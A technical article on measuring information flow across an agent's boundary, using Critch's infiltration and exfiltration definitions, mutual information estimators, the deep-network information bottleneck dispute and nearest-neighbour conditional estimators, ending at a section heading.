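# Estimating information flow across an agent's boundary, and the limits of mutual information estimators

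## Infiltration, exfiltration and the information measures behind them

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they fit into the world, a boundary is the part of a living system that stands between its inside and its outside, such as a cell membrane, a fence or a national border. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022) proposed two measures of how well a boundary separates the two sides. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the system without passing through the boundary, and exfiltration is the information that gets out in the same way. Critch had AI alignment problems in mind, such as confining an AI system to a box, but the definitions apply equally to a bacterium.

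Infiltration and exfiltration are both conditional mutual informations, a standard quantity in information theory. Calculating their exact values requires the probabilities of everything that can happen in the world, which nobody has written down for a bacterium. Whether one can estimate these values from recorded data or a model of the world is a separate question, and part of the difficulty comes from the definitions.

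### The world and its four parts

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends on the past only through the present one. A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the present state. This function and a distribution over starting states together determine the probability of every complete history. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics.

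Each state of the world then splits into four parts. The viscera, V, are the inside of the system, and the environment, E, is everything beyond its boundary. The boundary has two sides. The viscera mostly control the active boundary, A, which can be read as the system's actions, and the environment mostly controls the passive boundary, P, which can be read as the system's perceptions. The four parts need not be regions of space, but the split must be lossless, meaning that V, A, P and E together determine the whole state of the world, without overlap.

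A perfect boundary forbids four direct influences from one time step to the next. The environment may not act directly on the next viscera or the next active boundary, and the viscera may not act directly on the next passive boundary or the next environment. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plain-language account of the idea, gives the example of a light that activates the eyes, which then send information to the brain. In discrete time this takes two steps, light to eye and eye to brain, and a direct influence of the light on the brain would be infiltration. In the other direction, other people learn what someone thinks from words and actions, and direct mind-reading would be exfiltration. This account merges the active and passive boundaries into one, so it forbids only the direct influences between viscera and environment. Critch's version is stricter because it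 also forbids the environment from setting the system's next action without going through its perceptions.

Critch calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside independent of each other. This one is directed because it has an inward and an outward channel, and approximate because real boundaries leak. For example, viruses get in, and brain waves spread into the surrounding fields. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Gunnar Zarncke, 2025) goes further, claiming that boundaries have to leak because an agent could not otherwise learn from its environment or communicate. This does not hold under Critch's definition, which counts whatever arrives through P as perception rather than infiltration, so a system can learn a great deal about the world with zero infiltration.

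### Measures of information

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random variable is. If p(x) is the probability of the value x, then

H(X) = E[log 1/p(X)],

where E[·] stands for the average. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms it is the nat; one bit is 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. For a continuous variable a probability density takes the place of p, and the resulting differential entropy can be negative: a normal variable of standard deviation σ has ½ ln(2πeσ²) nats, which for σ = 0.1 comes to −0.88. Differences between such entropies still make sense, and the flows across a boundary are differences.

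Cross-entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who uses a model q while the data come from p:

H(p, q) = E[log 1/q(X)], with X drawn from p.

A forecaster who gives even odds on the nine-in-ten coin has a cross-entropy of 1 bit per toss. The excess over the true entropy, here 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL divergence), D(p‖q). It is zero when the model is exactly right and positive otherwise, so cross-entropy never falls below the true entropy. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping the two distributions can change its value. If the coin is fair and the forecaster expects heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.737 bits. *Overview of Information Theory, Computer Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) gives the same decomposition for conditional distributions, where conditional cross-entropy equals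 conditional entropy plus conditional KL divergence.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a report of it that is wrong one time in ten, the uncertainty about X is 1 bit before the report and 0.469 bits after it, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also the KL divergence from the true joint distribution of X and Y to the distribution they would have if their values were paired at random. Estimators that train a neural network to tell true pairs from random ones start from this KL divergence.

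Conditional mutual information does the same with a third variable already known. *Information Complexity and the Quest for Interactive Compression (A Survey)* (2015) defines it as

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Conditioning on Z can raise or lower the mutual information between X and Y. If X and Y are both exact copies of a fair coin Z, they share 1 bit, but none given Z. If X and Y are independent fair coins and Z records whether they match, they share no information until Z is known, and then they share 1 bit. So the ordinary mutual information between a system and its environment can't be used to infer the flow across the boundary in either direction.

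Two rules do most of the work in what follows. The chain rule splits the information in a pair of variables into successive parts:

I(X; Y₁, Y₂) = I(X; Y₁) + I(X; Y₂ | Y₁).

If X is the result of two fair coin flips, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the first and second flips, the total is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The rule also holds when every term is conditioned on another variable. No term is negative, so adding a variable to either side of the semicolon never lowers the total. By the data processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). For example, if a second messenger passes on the coin report and is also wrong one time in ten, the final report is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.320 bits instead of 0.531.

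### The two flows

Write V, A, P and E for the present state and V′, A′, P′ and E′ for the next one. Critch's definitions are then

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E).

Agg is any reasonable way of combining the values at different times, such as an average, a discounted average or a maximum. The symbol φ stands for a probability distribution over world histories, and neither formula has a value without one.

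Infiltration is the difference of uncertainties H(V′, A′ | V, A, P) − H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E). It measures how much, on average, knowing the present environment E reduces uncertainty about the next viscera V′ and active boundary A′ when the present viscera and boundary (V, A, P) are already known. It is also the smallest average error, measured by KL divergence, that a decision rule can have if it doesn't see the environment. Infiltration is zero when, given V, A and P, the next viscera and active boundary are independent of the present environment. Exfiltration measures how much knowing the viscera improves predictions of the outside when the present outside and boundary are already known.

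Both formulas condition on the present boundary, so an influence that starts from A or P adds nothing to either flow. They condition on the whole boundary, not a summary of it, because the split of the world is lossless. Critch writes that V, A, P and E "together describe literally everything in the world", and leaves compressed versions of the variables to later work. This is convenient for theory but a problem for measurement, because E contains every detail of the universe outside one organism, and no actual data set includes the variables in the definition.

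In the comments on Critch's essay, Scott Garrabrant, whose theory of Cartesian frames the essay resembles, first called the division of the boundary into A and P wrong. Critch answered that one could compute how much the viscera and the environment each control a feature, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, and assign the feature accordingly. Garrabrant still found a clean division "especially unrealistic", because both sides or neither may control some features. How features are assigned can change both measures. If a feature moves from A to P, both formulas still condition on the same variables, but the feature's next value leaves the left side of the infiltration formula and joins the left side of the exfiltration formula. By the chain rule, infiltration can then only fall or stay the same, and exfiltration can only rise or stay the same.

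Infiltration and exfiltration are closely related to transfer entropy, which neuroscientists and statisticians have long used. In its simplest form, the transfer entropy from a process y to a process x is I(x′; y | x), the information that the present y carries about the next x beyond what the present x already gives. Infiltration has the same form, with the next viscera and active boundary in place of x′, the environment in place of y, and the present system and boundary as the known variables. Much of what people have learnt about estimating transfer entropy also applies to infiltration.

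### A linear-Gaussian example

Suppose that each of the four parts is a single number, that all of them follow a joint normal distribution, and that the viscera change by the rule

V′ = aV + bP + cE + noise,

where the noise is normal, independent of the present state, and has standard deviation σ. The coefficient b describes the legitimate route through perception, and c describes the leak. Suppose also that A′ is independent of E given the rest, V′ included, as it is when the system picks its next action from its own state alone. By the chain rule the infiltration at one step is I(V′; E | V, A, P) plus a term for A′, and this second term is zero.

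What remains is a comparison of two variances. For someone who knows V, A, P and E, the only uncertainty about V′ is the noise, with variance σ². For someone who does not know E, there is the additional variance c²s², where s² is the variance of E given V, A and P. The entropy of a normal variable depends only on its variance, so the difference of the two entropies is half the logarithm of the ratio:

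infiltration = ½ ln((σ² + c²s²)/σ²) = ½ ln(1 + c²s²/σ²).

*Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives transfer entropy for Gaussian processes in the same form. With c = 0.1, s = 1 and σ = 0.1, the ratio of variances is 2 and the infiltration is ½ ln 2 = 0.347 nats, or half a bit. A leak ten times weaker, c = 0.01, gives about 0.007 bits. When the coupling is small, the flow is roughly proportional to its square.

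Calculating exfiltration requires an equation for the environment. If E′ contains a term gV and noise of standard deviation τ, and P′ is independent of V given the rest, then by the same argument exfiltration is ½ ln(1 + g²u²/τ²), where u² is the variance of V given A, P and E. The two flows can differ by any amount. When g = 0, for example, the system has infiltration of half a bit per step and no exfiltration.

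The quantity s measures how much of the environment the system and its boundary leave undetermined. It depends on φ, the distribution over histories, and is not a property of the leak. If P tracks the environment so closely that s drops from 1 to 0.1, infiltration drops from half a bit to 0.007 bits with c unchanged. If P tracks the environment perfectly, infiltration is zero for any c.

Incomplete records cause the opposite error. Suppose a boundary has no leak, so that c = 0, with b = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. Suppose also that P is currently an exact copy of E, the variance of E given V and A is 1, and the next action depends only on V and A. The true infiltration is zero. An analyst with no record of P can only compute I(V′; E | V, A), and gets half a bit, the same value as for the leaky boundary above. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) found this fault in a related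 setting. On tree-shaped networks of Gaussian variables, transfer entropy without the appropriate conditioning produced many nonexistent links, whereas a measure that conditioned on the right set of other variables was positive only for direct links.

When the variables are vectors, determinants of covariance matrices replace the variances. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009) showed this for transfer entropy. It also proved that, for Gaussian variables, transfer entropy equals Granger causality up to a factor of 2. Granger causality is an older statistic that compares the errors of two linear predictions. So for jointly Gaussian variables the problem reduces to linear regression, which makes this about the easiest case.

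### Estimators, bias and distribution-free bounds

An estimator is a rule for approximating an unknown quantity from samples. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate, over repeated sampling, and the true value. Its variance measures how much the estimates scatter across repetitions. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and either can be low while the other is high. For example, an estimator that always returns zero has no variance, but it is biased whenever the true value isn't zero.

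In the linear-Gaussian example, the natural estimator runs two regressions of V′, one on V, A and P and one on V, A, P and E, and takes half the logarithm of the ratio of their residual sums of squares. With 1,000 independent samples and the half-bit leak, the estimates centre very nearly on 0.5 bits, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 bits. If the environment instead has 500 coordinates and none of them leak, the true infiltration is zero. But the second regression now has 500 more coefficients than the first, and by chance alone these absorb about half of the residual squared error. The estimator therefore still returns about half a bit, with about the same scatter. Repeating the experiment would not expose the mistake, because nearly all of the error is bias. If the system is known to be linear and Gaussian, dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom removes almost all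 of this bias. No such correction is readily available for a system of unknown form.

Zarncke's program for finding agents in unlabelled time series needed many samples, even though its test data came from simulated agents that were simple state machines. The program groups variables by their mutual information, tests whether each group has a Markov blanket up to a small leftover of mutual information, and tries again with fewer groups if the test fails. With too few samples, it tended to misclassify variables that seldom changed, so Zarncke altered the simulation to avoid rare changes of state. Transfer entropy estimates were also known to be hard to test for significance. Barnett, Barrett and Seth wrote in 2009 that they knew of no general result on how these estimates are distributed in large samples, although one existed for Granger causality.

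Sometimes an estimate is not enough and one wants a guarantee, for example that infiltration is at least, or at most, 0.1 bits. A guarantee from samples can only hold with high probability, because any sample may be unrepresentative. It is distribution-free if it holds with that probability whatever distribution produced the data. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) defines a lower bound as any mapping, whether a formula, a neural network or anything else, from N samples to a number that, for every possible distribution, is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Certifying a flow means giving a lower or upper bound that is valid in this sense.

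Zero is a valid lower bound on any mutual information, and infinity is a valid upper bound, whatever the distribution. The question is how much tighter a bound can be while still holding for every distribution. The corrected regression estimate cannot provide such a bound, because its good behaviour depends on the linear-Gaussian form, and a distribution-free bound has to hold even when V′ depends on E in a way that no regression would detect. McAllester and Stratos also assume that the samples are drawn independently from one distribution. A recording of a single organism does not meet that condition as it stands, since each state depends on the one before, and the flow at a given time is a property of many possible histories, of which the recording is one.

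## How noise, resolution and time averaging fix the value of a flow

The linear-Gaussian example gave an infiltration of half a bit because the noise in the viscera had a fixed size and time advanced in fixed steps. Critch's definitions specify neither. Until someone specifies the noise, the resolution of the states and the length of a step, the flow has no definite value to estimate, however much data there is.

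### Deterministic worlds with discrete states

Suppose that the states of the world are discrete and that each state completely determines the next. Someone who knows V, A, P and E then also knows the next state, so the term H(V′, A′ | V, A, P, E) in the formula for infiltration is zero. What remains is

infiltration = H(V′, A′ | V, A, P).

So everything about the next viscera and active boundary that the present viscera and boundary do not determine counts as flow from the environment. A system in such a world cannot generate its own randomness. If its next action looks random to someone who knows V, A and P, the randomness must come from E, the only other part of the world.

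A cellular automaton is a simple world of this kind. It is a grid of cells that all change at once, by a fixed rule that depends only on nearby cells. Consider an endless row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. Let a block of cells be the viscera, with one passive cell at its left end and one active cell at its right end, and let all other cells be the environment. If the cells start as independent fair coins, they remain so at every later step. The next state of the viscera depends only on V, A and P, so it adds nothing to the flow. But the active cell has a neighbour in the environment, so given only V, A and P, its next value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The infiltration is therefore 1 bit per step. The exfiltration is also 1 bit per step, by the mirror image of this argument.

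Both flows are zero if the boundary is thicker, with an active cell next to the viscera and a passive cell outside it at each end of the block. Then no active or visceral cell touches the environment, and no passive or environmental cell touches the viscera.

The flow depends on the starting distribution as much as on the rule. If the row always starts from one fixed pattern, nothing in its history is uncertain, every entropy is zero, and even the thin boundary has no infiltration.

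### Continuous states

Without noise, the running example becomes V′ = aV + bP + cE. Someone who knows V, A, P and E can calculate V′ to any number of decimal places. Without E they can't, and every further decimal place is more information, so the flow is infinite for any nonzero c and zero for c = 0. It shows whether there is a leak, but not how large the leak is. A discrete environment doesn't help much. If E is a switch that is on or off with equal probability whatever the values of V, A and P, the flow is 1 bit whether c is 10 or a billionth.

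Rounding V′ to the nearest multiple of some width δ makes the flow finite. For small δ it is approximately

½ ln(2πe c²s²) + ln(1/δ),

where s is again the standard deviation of E given V, A and P. With c = 0.1 and s = 1, this comes to 3.72 nats for δ = 0.01 and 6.02 nats for δ = 0.001. Each extra decimal place adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, without limit. A leak ten times weaker takes away the same 2.30 nats, so nobody can tell a strong leak from a finely recorded one without knowing δ.

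Noise also makes the flow finite, and its size affects the flow's value in much the same way. In the running example, cutting the noise level σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the infiltration from 0.35 to 2.31 nats with the leak unchanged. Unlike δ, which the analyst chooses, σ is a property of the world that an experimenter can try to measure.

Rounding does less harm when the world contains noise. McAllester and Stratos prove that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the least upper bound of the values obtained by dividing them into bins. If V, A and P are known exactly, a binned flow therefore never exceeds the true one, and it approaches the true one as the bins shrink. In the running example, the binned flow would level off at 0.35 nats with σ = 0.1 but keep rising without noise. Checking whether the flow levels off is useful in principle, but it assumes that the bin probabilities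 are known. With a finite sample, the estimates level off for another reason, described below.

### The dispute over information flow in deep networks

Neural network researchers had the same problem with a quantity similar to infiltration. A deep neural network passes its input X through successive layers of artificial neurons. If T is the activity of one layer, I(X;T) measures how much information about the input reaches that layer.

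Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained small networks to sort 4,096 equally likely patterns of twelve binary inputs into two classes. The neurons used the tanh function, whose output flattens out at −1 and 1. To calculate I(X;T), they divided each neuron's output into 30 equal bins, and repeated the calculation for 50 random initialisations. During training, I(X;T) first rose and then slowly fell. They called the fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of the training procedure, and believed it largely explained why deep networks do well on new data.

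However, these networks are deterministic once their weights are fixed. Because tanh is strictly increasing, different inputs produce different activity in every layer for all but a negligible set of weights. The true I(X;T) is therefore the entropy of the input, log₂ 4096 = 12 bits or 8.3 nats, throughout training. For continuous inputs it is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, recalculated the curves with smaller and smaller bins and found that they converged to 8.3 nats. So the fall in the published curves came from the bins, not from a fall in mutual information.

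Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, explained how binning can make the measured information rise and then fall during training. In their simplest model, a single tanh neuron receives a normally distributed input multiplied by a weight. Increasing a small weight spreads the outputs over more bins, which raises the binned information. When the weight is very large, nearly all outputs lie close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, leaving about 1 bit. Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network moves from the first case to the second. With ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, outputs can grow without limit, and the binned information only increased.

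They also tried different bins on the tanh network. With narrower bins near −1 and 1, most layers showed no compression. At the computer's full precision, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout. The randomness of training did not matter either, since a training procedure without it gave similar curves. ReLU networks performed well on new data without compression, and some tanh networks compressed while overfitting.

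Saxe and colleagues showed that one obvious remedy, adding noise to the recorded activity before calculating the information, makes the result depend on arbitrary units. Consider a linear network with one hidden neuron, in which the input has variance 1 and both weights are 1. Changing the input weight to 0.1 and the output weight to 10 leaves the network's output the same. But if the analyst adds noise of standard deviation 1 to the hidden activity, the change reduces the information from 0.35 to 0.005 nats. The same would happen to an infiltration estimate if someone switched V′ from metres to kilometres but added noise with the same numerical standard deviation. Noise that is physically part of the system is rescaled along with the signal when the units change, so the flow stays the same.

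For this reason Goldfeld and colleagues built the noise into the network. Every hidden neuron added independent normal noise of standard deviation β to its output before passing it on, both during and after training. I(X;T) then depends on the weights and describes the network as it actually runs. Small amounts of noise did little harm. On a standard handwritten digit recognition task, the networks made about 50 errors with no noise and 51 with β = 0.1, but 2,200 with β = 0.5.

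In some of these noisy networks the information did fall during training, and Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to clustering. Training moved the representations of inputs from the same class closer together, until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The binned measure tracked the same clustering in networks without noise, so the original curves did reflect a real change in the representations. But even when the noise is part of the network, the information depends on how large the noise is. In a single neuron with four possible inputs and little noise (β = 0.01), the information dipped twice during training as the outputs of one class merged. With much larger noise, those outputs were indistinguishable from the start, and the information only rose as the two classes moved apart.

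Later work has mostly accepted this diagnosis. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) treats it as settled that finite values generally require an added choice, such as binning or injected noise. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the binned analysis for five activation functions and found compression only for tanh. Their own measure, based on the information that input features carry jointly but not separately, fell during training for all five. This does not show that I(X;T) fell, because the two quantities are different.

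Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, removed the ambiguity by studying networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. As in the cellular automaton, the mutual information is then finite and equals an entropy, H(T). They estimated this entropy by using the observed frequencies of the activity patterns as probabilities. With N samples, this estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits. In their test with 1,000 samples of independent binary variables, the estimate began to fall below the true entropy at seven or eight variables and then levelled off near 10 bits, while the true entropy kept growing. They estimate that 10,000 samples are enough for a layer of about ten neurons, and that an earlier study of neurons with 8-bit outputs would have needed about 10³⁵ samples for a layer of eight.

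Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks within the reliable range. In a large majority of the experiments, the information showed compression, ending at least 25% below its peak. Compression had no consistent relation to performance. Rank correlations between information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the task and network design. So compression can be real when the information has a definite value, but these results don't support the claim that it explains good performance.

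*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measures, instead of mutual information, the fraction of the variance in a layer's input that a simple decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. This fraction is always finite, but it depends on the decoder.

### The length of a time step

The resolution of time steps is crucial for measurement, although in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch leaves it to future work and writes that he doesn't think it crucial. In the cellular automaton with the thick boundary, both flows are zero when every state is recorded. If only every second state is recorded, each active cell's new value depends on a cell two places away in the environment, so infiltration rises to 2 bits per recorded step, one from each end. With every third state, it is 4 bits. The influence still travels through the passive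 cells, but the record omits the states in which it was there. A step must therefore be short enough for the boundary to register an influence before the inside responds.

The flow per step also depends on the step's length. Suppose that over a step of length h the leak adds chE to the viscera, and that the noise accumulates like Brownian motion, with variance σ²h. Infiltration per step is then ½ ln(1 + c²s²h/σ²). With c = 0.1, s = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is 0.35 nats for h = 1 but only 0.048 nats for h = 0.1. As h shrinks, the flow per step goes to zero, while the flow per unit of time approaches 0.5 nats. Results from two studies of the same organism can therefore be compared only if both studies report a rate or use the same step.

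Garrabrant raised a deeper objection in his comments on the essay, where he called the "time-embedded picture" wrong. He thinks time and boundaries are both mostly about some variables making others independent, so a definition of a boundary should not take linear time for granted. He admitted that for most of his objections he had little idea how to put the alternative into practice.

### One long history or many short ones

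With many independent runs of the same world, an analyst has many samples for each time t and can estimate each flow separately. A recording of one organism provides only one sample for each t, so the analyst has to pool samples from different times.

Pooling is safe if the process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities don't change over time, and if a single history eventually visits all states as often as the distribution φ implies. A growing or ageing organism is not stationary. Because Critch's transition function is the same at every step, the chain rule gives the resulting error exactly:

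pooled flow = average flow + I(V′, A′; t | V, A, P),

where t is the time of a randomly chosen sample. The last term is never negative, so with unlimited data pooling can only overstate the average flow. Suppose that in every history a lamp in the environment follows the same irregular schedule, on half the time, and that its light directly sets the next viscera. At any given time the state of the lamp is certain, and the infiltration is zero. The pooled samples give about 1 bit. Someone looking for leaks may well prefer the pooled answer, but it is not the quantity that Critch defined.

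Successive samples also resemble each other, so a recording contains less information than its number of samples suggests. For the average of a series in which each value depends on the previous one with correlation ρ, N samples are equivalent to about N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 10,000 samples are equivalent to 526. Recording ten times as often gives 100,000 samples but raises the correlation between neighbours to about 0.99, so they are equivalent to only 527. An estimate of flow won't follow this formula exactly, but there too, only a longer recording or more runs will add much information.

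### Averages and maxima

The average flow across a boundary over time can differ greatly from the maximum. If 5 bits get in at one step and nothing at the other 99, the average is 0.05 bits per step and the maximum is 5. The maximum is the relevant figure for a container that must never leak.

A discounted average is also much harder to estimate than an equally weighted one. Averaging 100 independent estimates equally cuts their random error to a tenth, though any bias they share remains. Discounting makes this reduction smaller because the average then depends mainly on the first few steps. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the random error never falls below about 23% of that of a single estimate, however long the history.

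Taking the maximum turns random errors into bias, because the largest estimate tends to be one whose error was positive. If the true flow is the same at all 100 times and the errors are normal, the largest estimate is on average about 2.5 standard errors too high. For the half-bit leak, with its standard error of 0.03 bits, the reported maximum would be about 0.58 bits. The bias grows with the length of the history, reaching nearly 3.9 standard errors at 10,000 time steps.

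If there are many runs, the analyst can use half of them to find the time with the largest estimated flow and the other half to estimate the flow at that time. This removes the upward bias from the selection, but the result will tend to be too low if the first half picks the wrong time. In a single stationary recording, the true flow is the same at every step, so taking the maximum over different stretches only selects the stretch whose estimate has the largest upward error.

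## Nearest-neighbour estimators

Once the noise, resolution and time step are fixed, an information flow has a definite value, which we can try to estimate from samples. The simplest method divides the variables into bins and counts the samples in each, but the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, and most of them stay empty. Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between samples instead. They adapt to the data by using smaller neighbourhoods where samples are dense, and they remain the usual choice for low-dimensional continuous variables.

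### Entropy from distances

In 1987, Kozachenko and Leonenko proposed estimating entropy from the distance between each sample and its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small whole number. A short distance means the probability density around the sample is high.

To make this exact, define the distance between two samples as the largest difference in any one coordinate, so that the points within distance r of a sample fill a cube of side 2r. Let r be the distance from one of N samples to its k-th neighbour, and let p be the probability that a new sample would land in the cube. Nobody knows p, but the average of its logarithm is the same for every continuous distribution:

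E[ln p] = ψ(k) − ψ(N).

Here ψ is the digamma function, with ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n. For large n, ψ(n) is close to ln n, so the formula is roughly ln(k/N) with a correction for small counts.

If the density is constant inside the cube, then p is the density times the volume (2r)^d, where d is the number of coordinates. Solving for the logarithm of the density and averaging over all samples gives the estimate

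H(X) ≈ ψ(N) − ψ(k) + d × average of ln(2r).

The only approximation in this argument is that the density is constant within each cube. This works well when the cubes are small compared with the distances over which the density changes. Both failures described below come from cubes that are too large for the approximation to hold.

### The Kraskov estimator

Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), but if the three entropies were estimated separately, their errors would not cancel. The error from assuming constant density around each point depends on the distance to its k-th neighbour, which is much larger in the joint space than in X or Y alone. For example, with 10,000 points spread evenly over a square, the small square expected to hold one point spans 1% of each axis, while the interval expected to hold one point on the X axis alone spans 0.01%.

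Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoided this by using the same radius in all three spaces. The entropy formula holds for any k, so nothing prevents the analyst from using a different k for each sample and each space. Their procedure for one sample is:

1. Find the distance r to its k-th neighbour in the joint space of X and Y.
2. Count the other samples whose X value is closer than r. Call this number n_x.
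3. Count the other samples whose Y value is closer than r. Call this number n_y.

The terms in ln(2r) now drop out, because they enter the joint entropy exactly as often as they enter the other two together. What remains contains only counts:

I(X;Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

The errors cancel only partly. The joint density can vary within the cube in ways that the separate densities of X and Y do not, and the radius r equals the distance to a neighbour in only one of the two smaller spaces.

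An illustration by Kraskov and colleagues has k = 1, n_x = 5 and n_y = 3. If the sample has 100 points in all, this point contributes

ψ(1) + ψ(100) − ψ(6) − ψ(4) = −0.577 + 4.600 − 1.706 − 1.256 = 1.06 nats.

The contribution is positive because the point has a neighbour closer than chance would suggest. If X and Y were independent, with 5 of the other 99 points in the vertical strip and 3 in the horizontal one, we would expect only about 0.15 points where the strips cross. Other points can contribute negative amounts, and the average can also be negative, although true mutual information never is.

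In simulations by Kraskov and colleagues, the average estimate was zero, within statistical error, whenever X and Y were independent. This held for every distribution, dimension and sample size they tried. They conjectured that it holds in general but had no proof. If they are right, the estimator avoids the error of the uncorrected regression estimate, which gave half a bit of flow from 500 irrelevant coordinates.

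Increasing k reduces the random scatter of the estimate but enlarges the cubes, which raises the bias. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring mutual information. For testing whether two variables are independent, they recommend a very large k, up to half the sample size, because bias matters little there.

The estimate depends on the units of measurement because the estimator compares differences in X with differences in Y to find nearest neighbours. The true mutual information does not depend on the units. For one heavily skewed distribution, the estimator failed on the raw values but gave excellent results on their logarithms. A common precaution is to rescale every coordinate to the same variance or replace each value with its rank.

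### The conditional version

Infiltration requires a conditional estimate. Frenzel and Pompe published one in 2007, using the identity

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X,Z) + H(Y,Z) − H(Z) − H(X,Y,Z)

and, again, one radius for all four terms. For each sample, find the distance to its k-th neighbour in the joint space of X, Y and Z. Then count the samples that are closer than this in Z alone, in X and Z together, and in Y and Z together. If m_Z, m_XZ and m_YZ are these counts, with the sample itself included, the estimate is

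I(X;Y|Z) ≈ ψ(k) + average of [ψ(m_Z) − ψ(m_XZ) − ψ(m_YZ)].

For infiltration, X is the next viscera and active boundary (V′, A′), Y is the environment E, and Z is the present system and boundary (V, A, P). The counts then have a simple reading. Suppose that at 40 recorded moments, the chosen one included, the system and its boundary were in nearly the same state. At 12 of these the next inside was also nearly the same, and at 10 the environment was. If the environment had no further influence, about 12 × 10/40 = 3 moments would match in both respects. If 5 do, so that k = 5, the contribution is

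ψ(5) + ψ(40) − ψ(12) − ψ(10) = 1.506 + 3.676 − 2.443 − 2.252 = 0.49 nats.

The formula assumes continuous variables. In data with discrete parts, such as a channel that is open or closed, many samples coincide and the distance to the k-th neighbour can be zero. Mesner and Shalizi (2019), in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables*, handled this by raising k to include every sample tied with the k-th neighbour. They proved that their estimator converges to the true value as the number of samples grows.

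### Runge's test for a leak

An estimate of 0.05 nats might come from a small leak or from chance, and no formula gives how much the conditional estimator varies in finite samples. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, shuffled the data to estimate the values that chance alone would produce.

Runge's local shuffle gives each moment the next state (V′, A′) of another moment at which V, A and P were nearly the same. This approximately preserves the next state's dependence on the system and its boundary (V, A and P) and removes any further dependence on the environment E. An ordinary shuffle, which pairs next states with moments at random, would also destroy the dependence on V, A and P, which exists whether or not the boundary leaks. Repeating the local shuffle 1,000 times gives 1,000 estimates for a boundary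 without a leak. The p-value is the fraction of them that are at least as large as the estimate from the original data.

The test's accuracy depends on how many neighbours the shuffle draws from. If it draws from too many, it also breaks part of the dependence on V, A and P, so the shuffled estimates come out too low and the test gives false positives. With only one to three, the shuffled data resemble the original too closely and the test misses real dependence. In Runge's simulations, five to ten neighbours worked over a wide range of sample sizes.

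Runge tried the test on samples of 50 to 2,000 points with one to ten conditioning coordinates, and it mostly kept the false alarm rate near the intended 5%. Kernel-based tests, which rely on large-sample approximations, did so less reliably below about 1,000 points. On one standard example of dependent variables, Runge's test detected the dependence in 78% of trials with 50 samples and 98% with 100, compared with 16% and 48% for one kernel test. It did worse on an example with binary variables, where the false alarm rate reached 8% with 50 samples. *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables* (2023) later combined the same kind of shuffle with estimators designed for such data.

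These experiments have two limitations as evidence about a living boundary. First, when Runge measured how often the test finds real dependence, the conditioning variables were unrelated to X and Y. Adding more of them hardly reduced the success rate, but Runge warns that it might reduce it more in other set-ups. An organism is a different set-up because its next state depends heavily on its present one. Second, the test doesn't measure the size of the leak. Runge recommends setting k to between a tenth and a fifth of the sample size, which suits testing but limits the estimate. Each sample point contributes at most ψ(m_Z) − ψ(k), and m_Z cannot exceed the sample size. With k at a fifth of the sample size, no estimate can exceed about ln 5 = 1.61 nats, however large the true flow.

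Good results in simulations also do not guarantee good results on every distribution, because no conditional independence test for continuous variables can perform well on all of them.

### Neighbours that are not near

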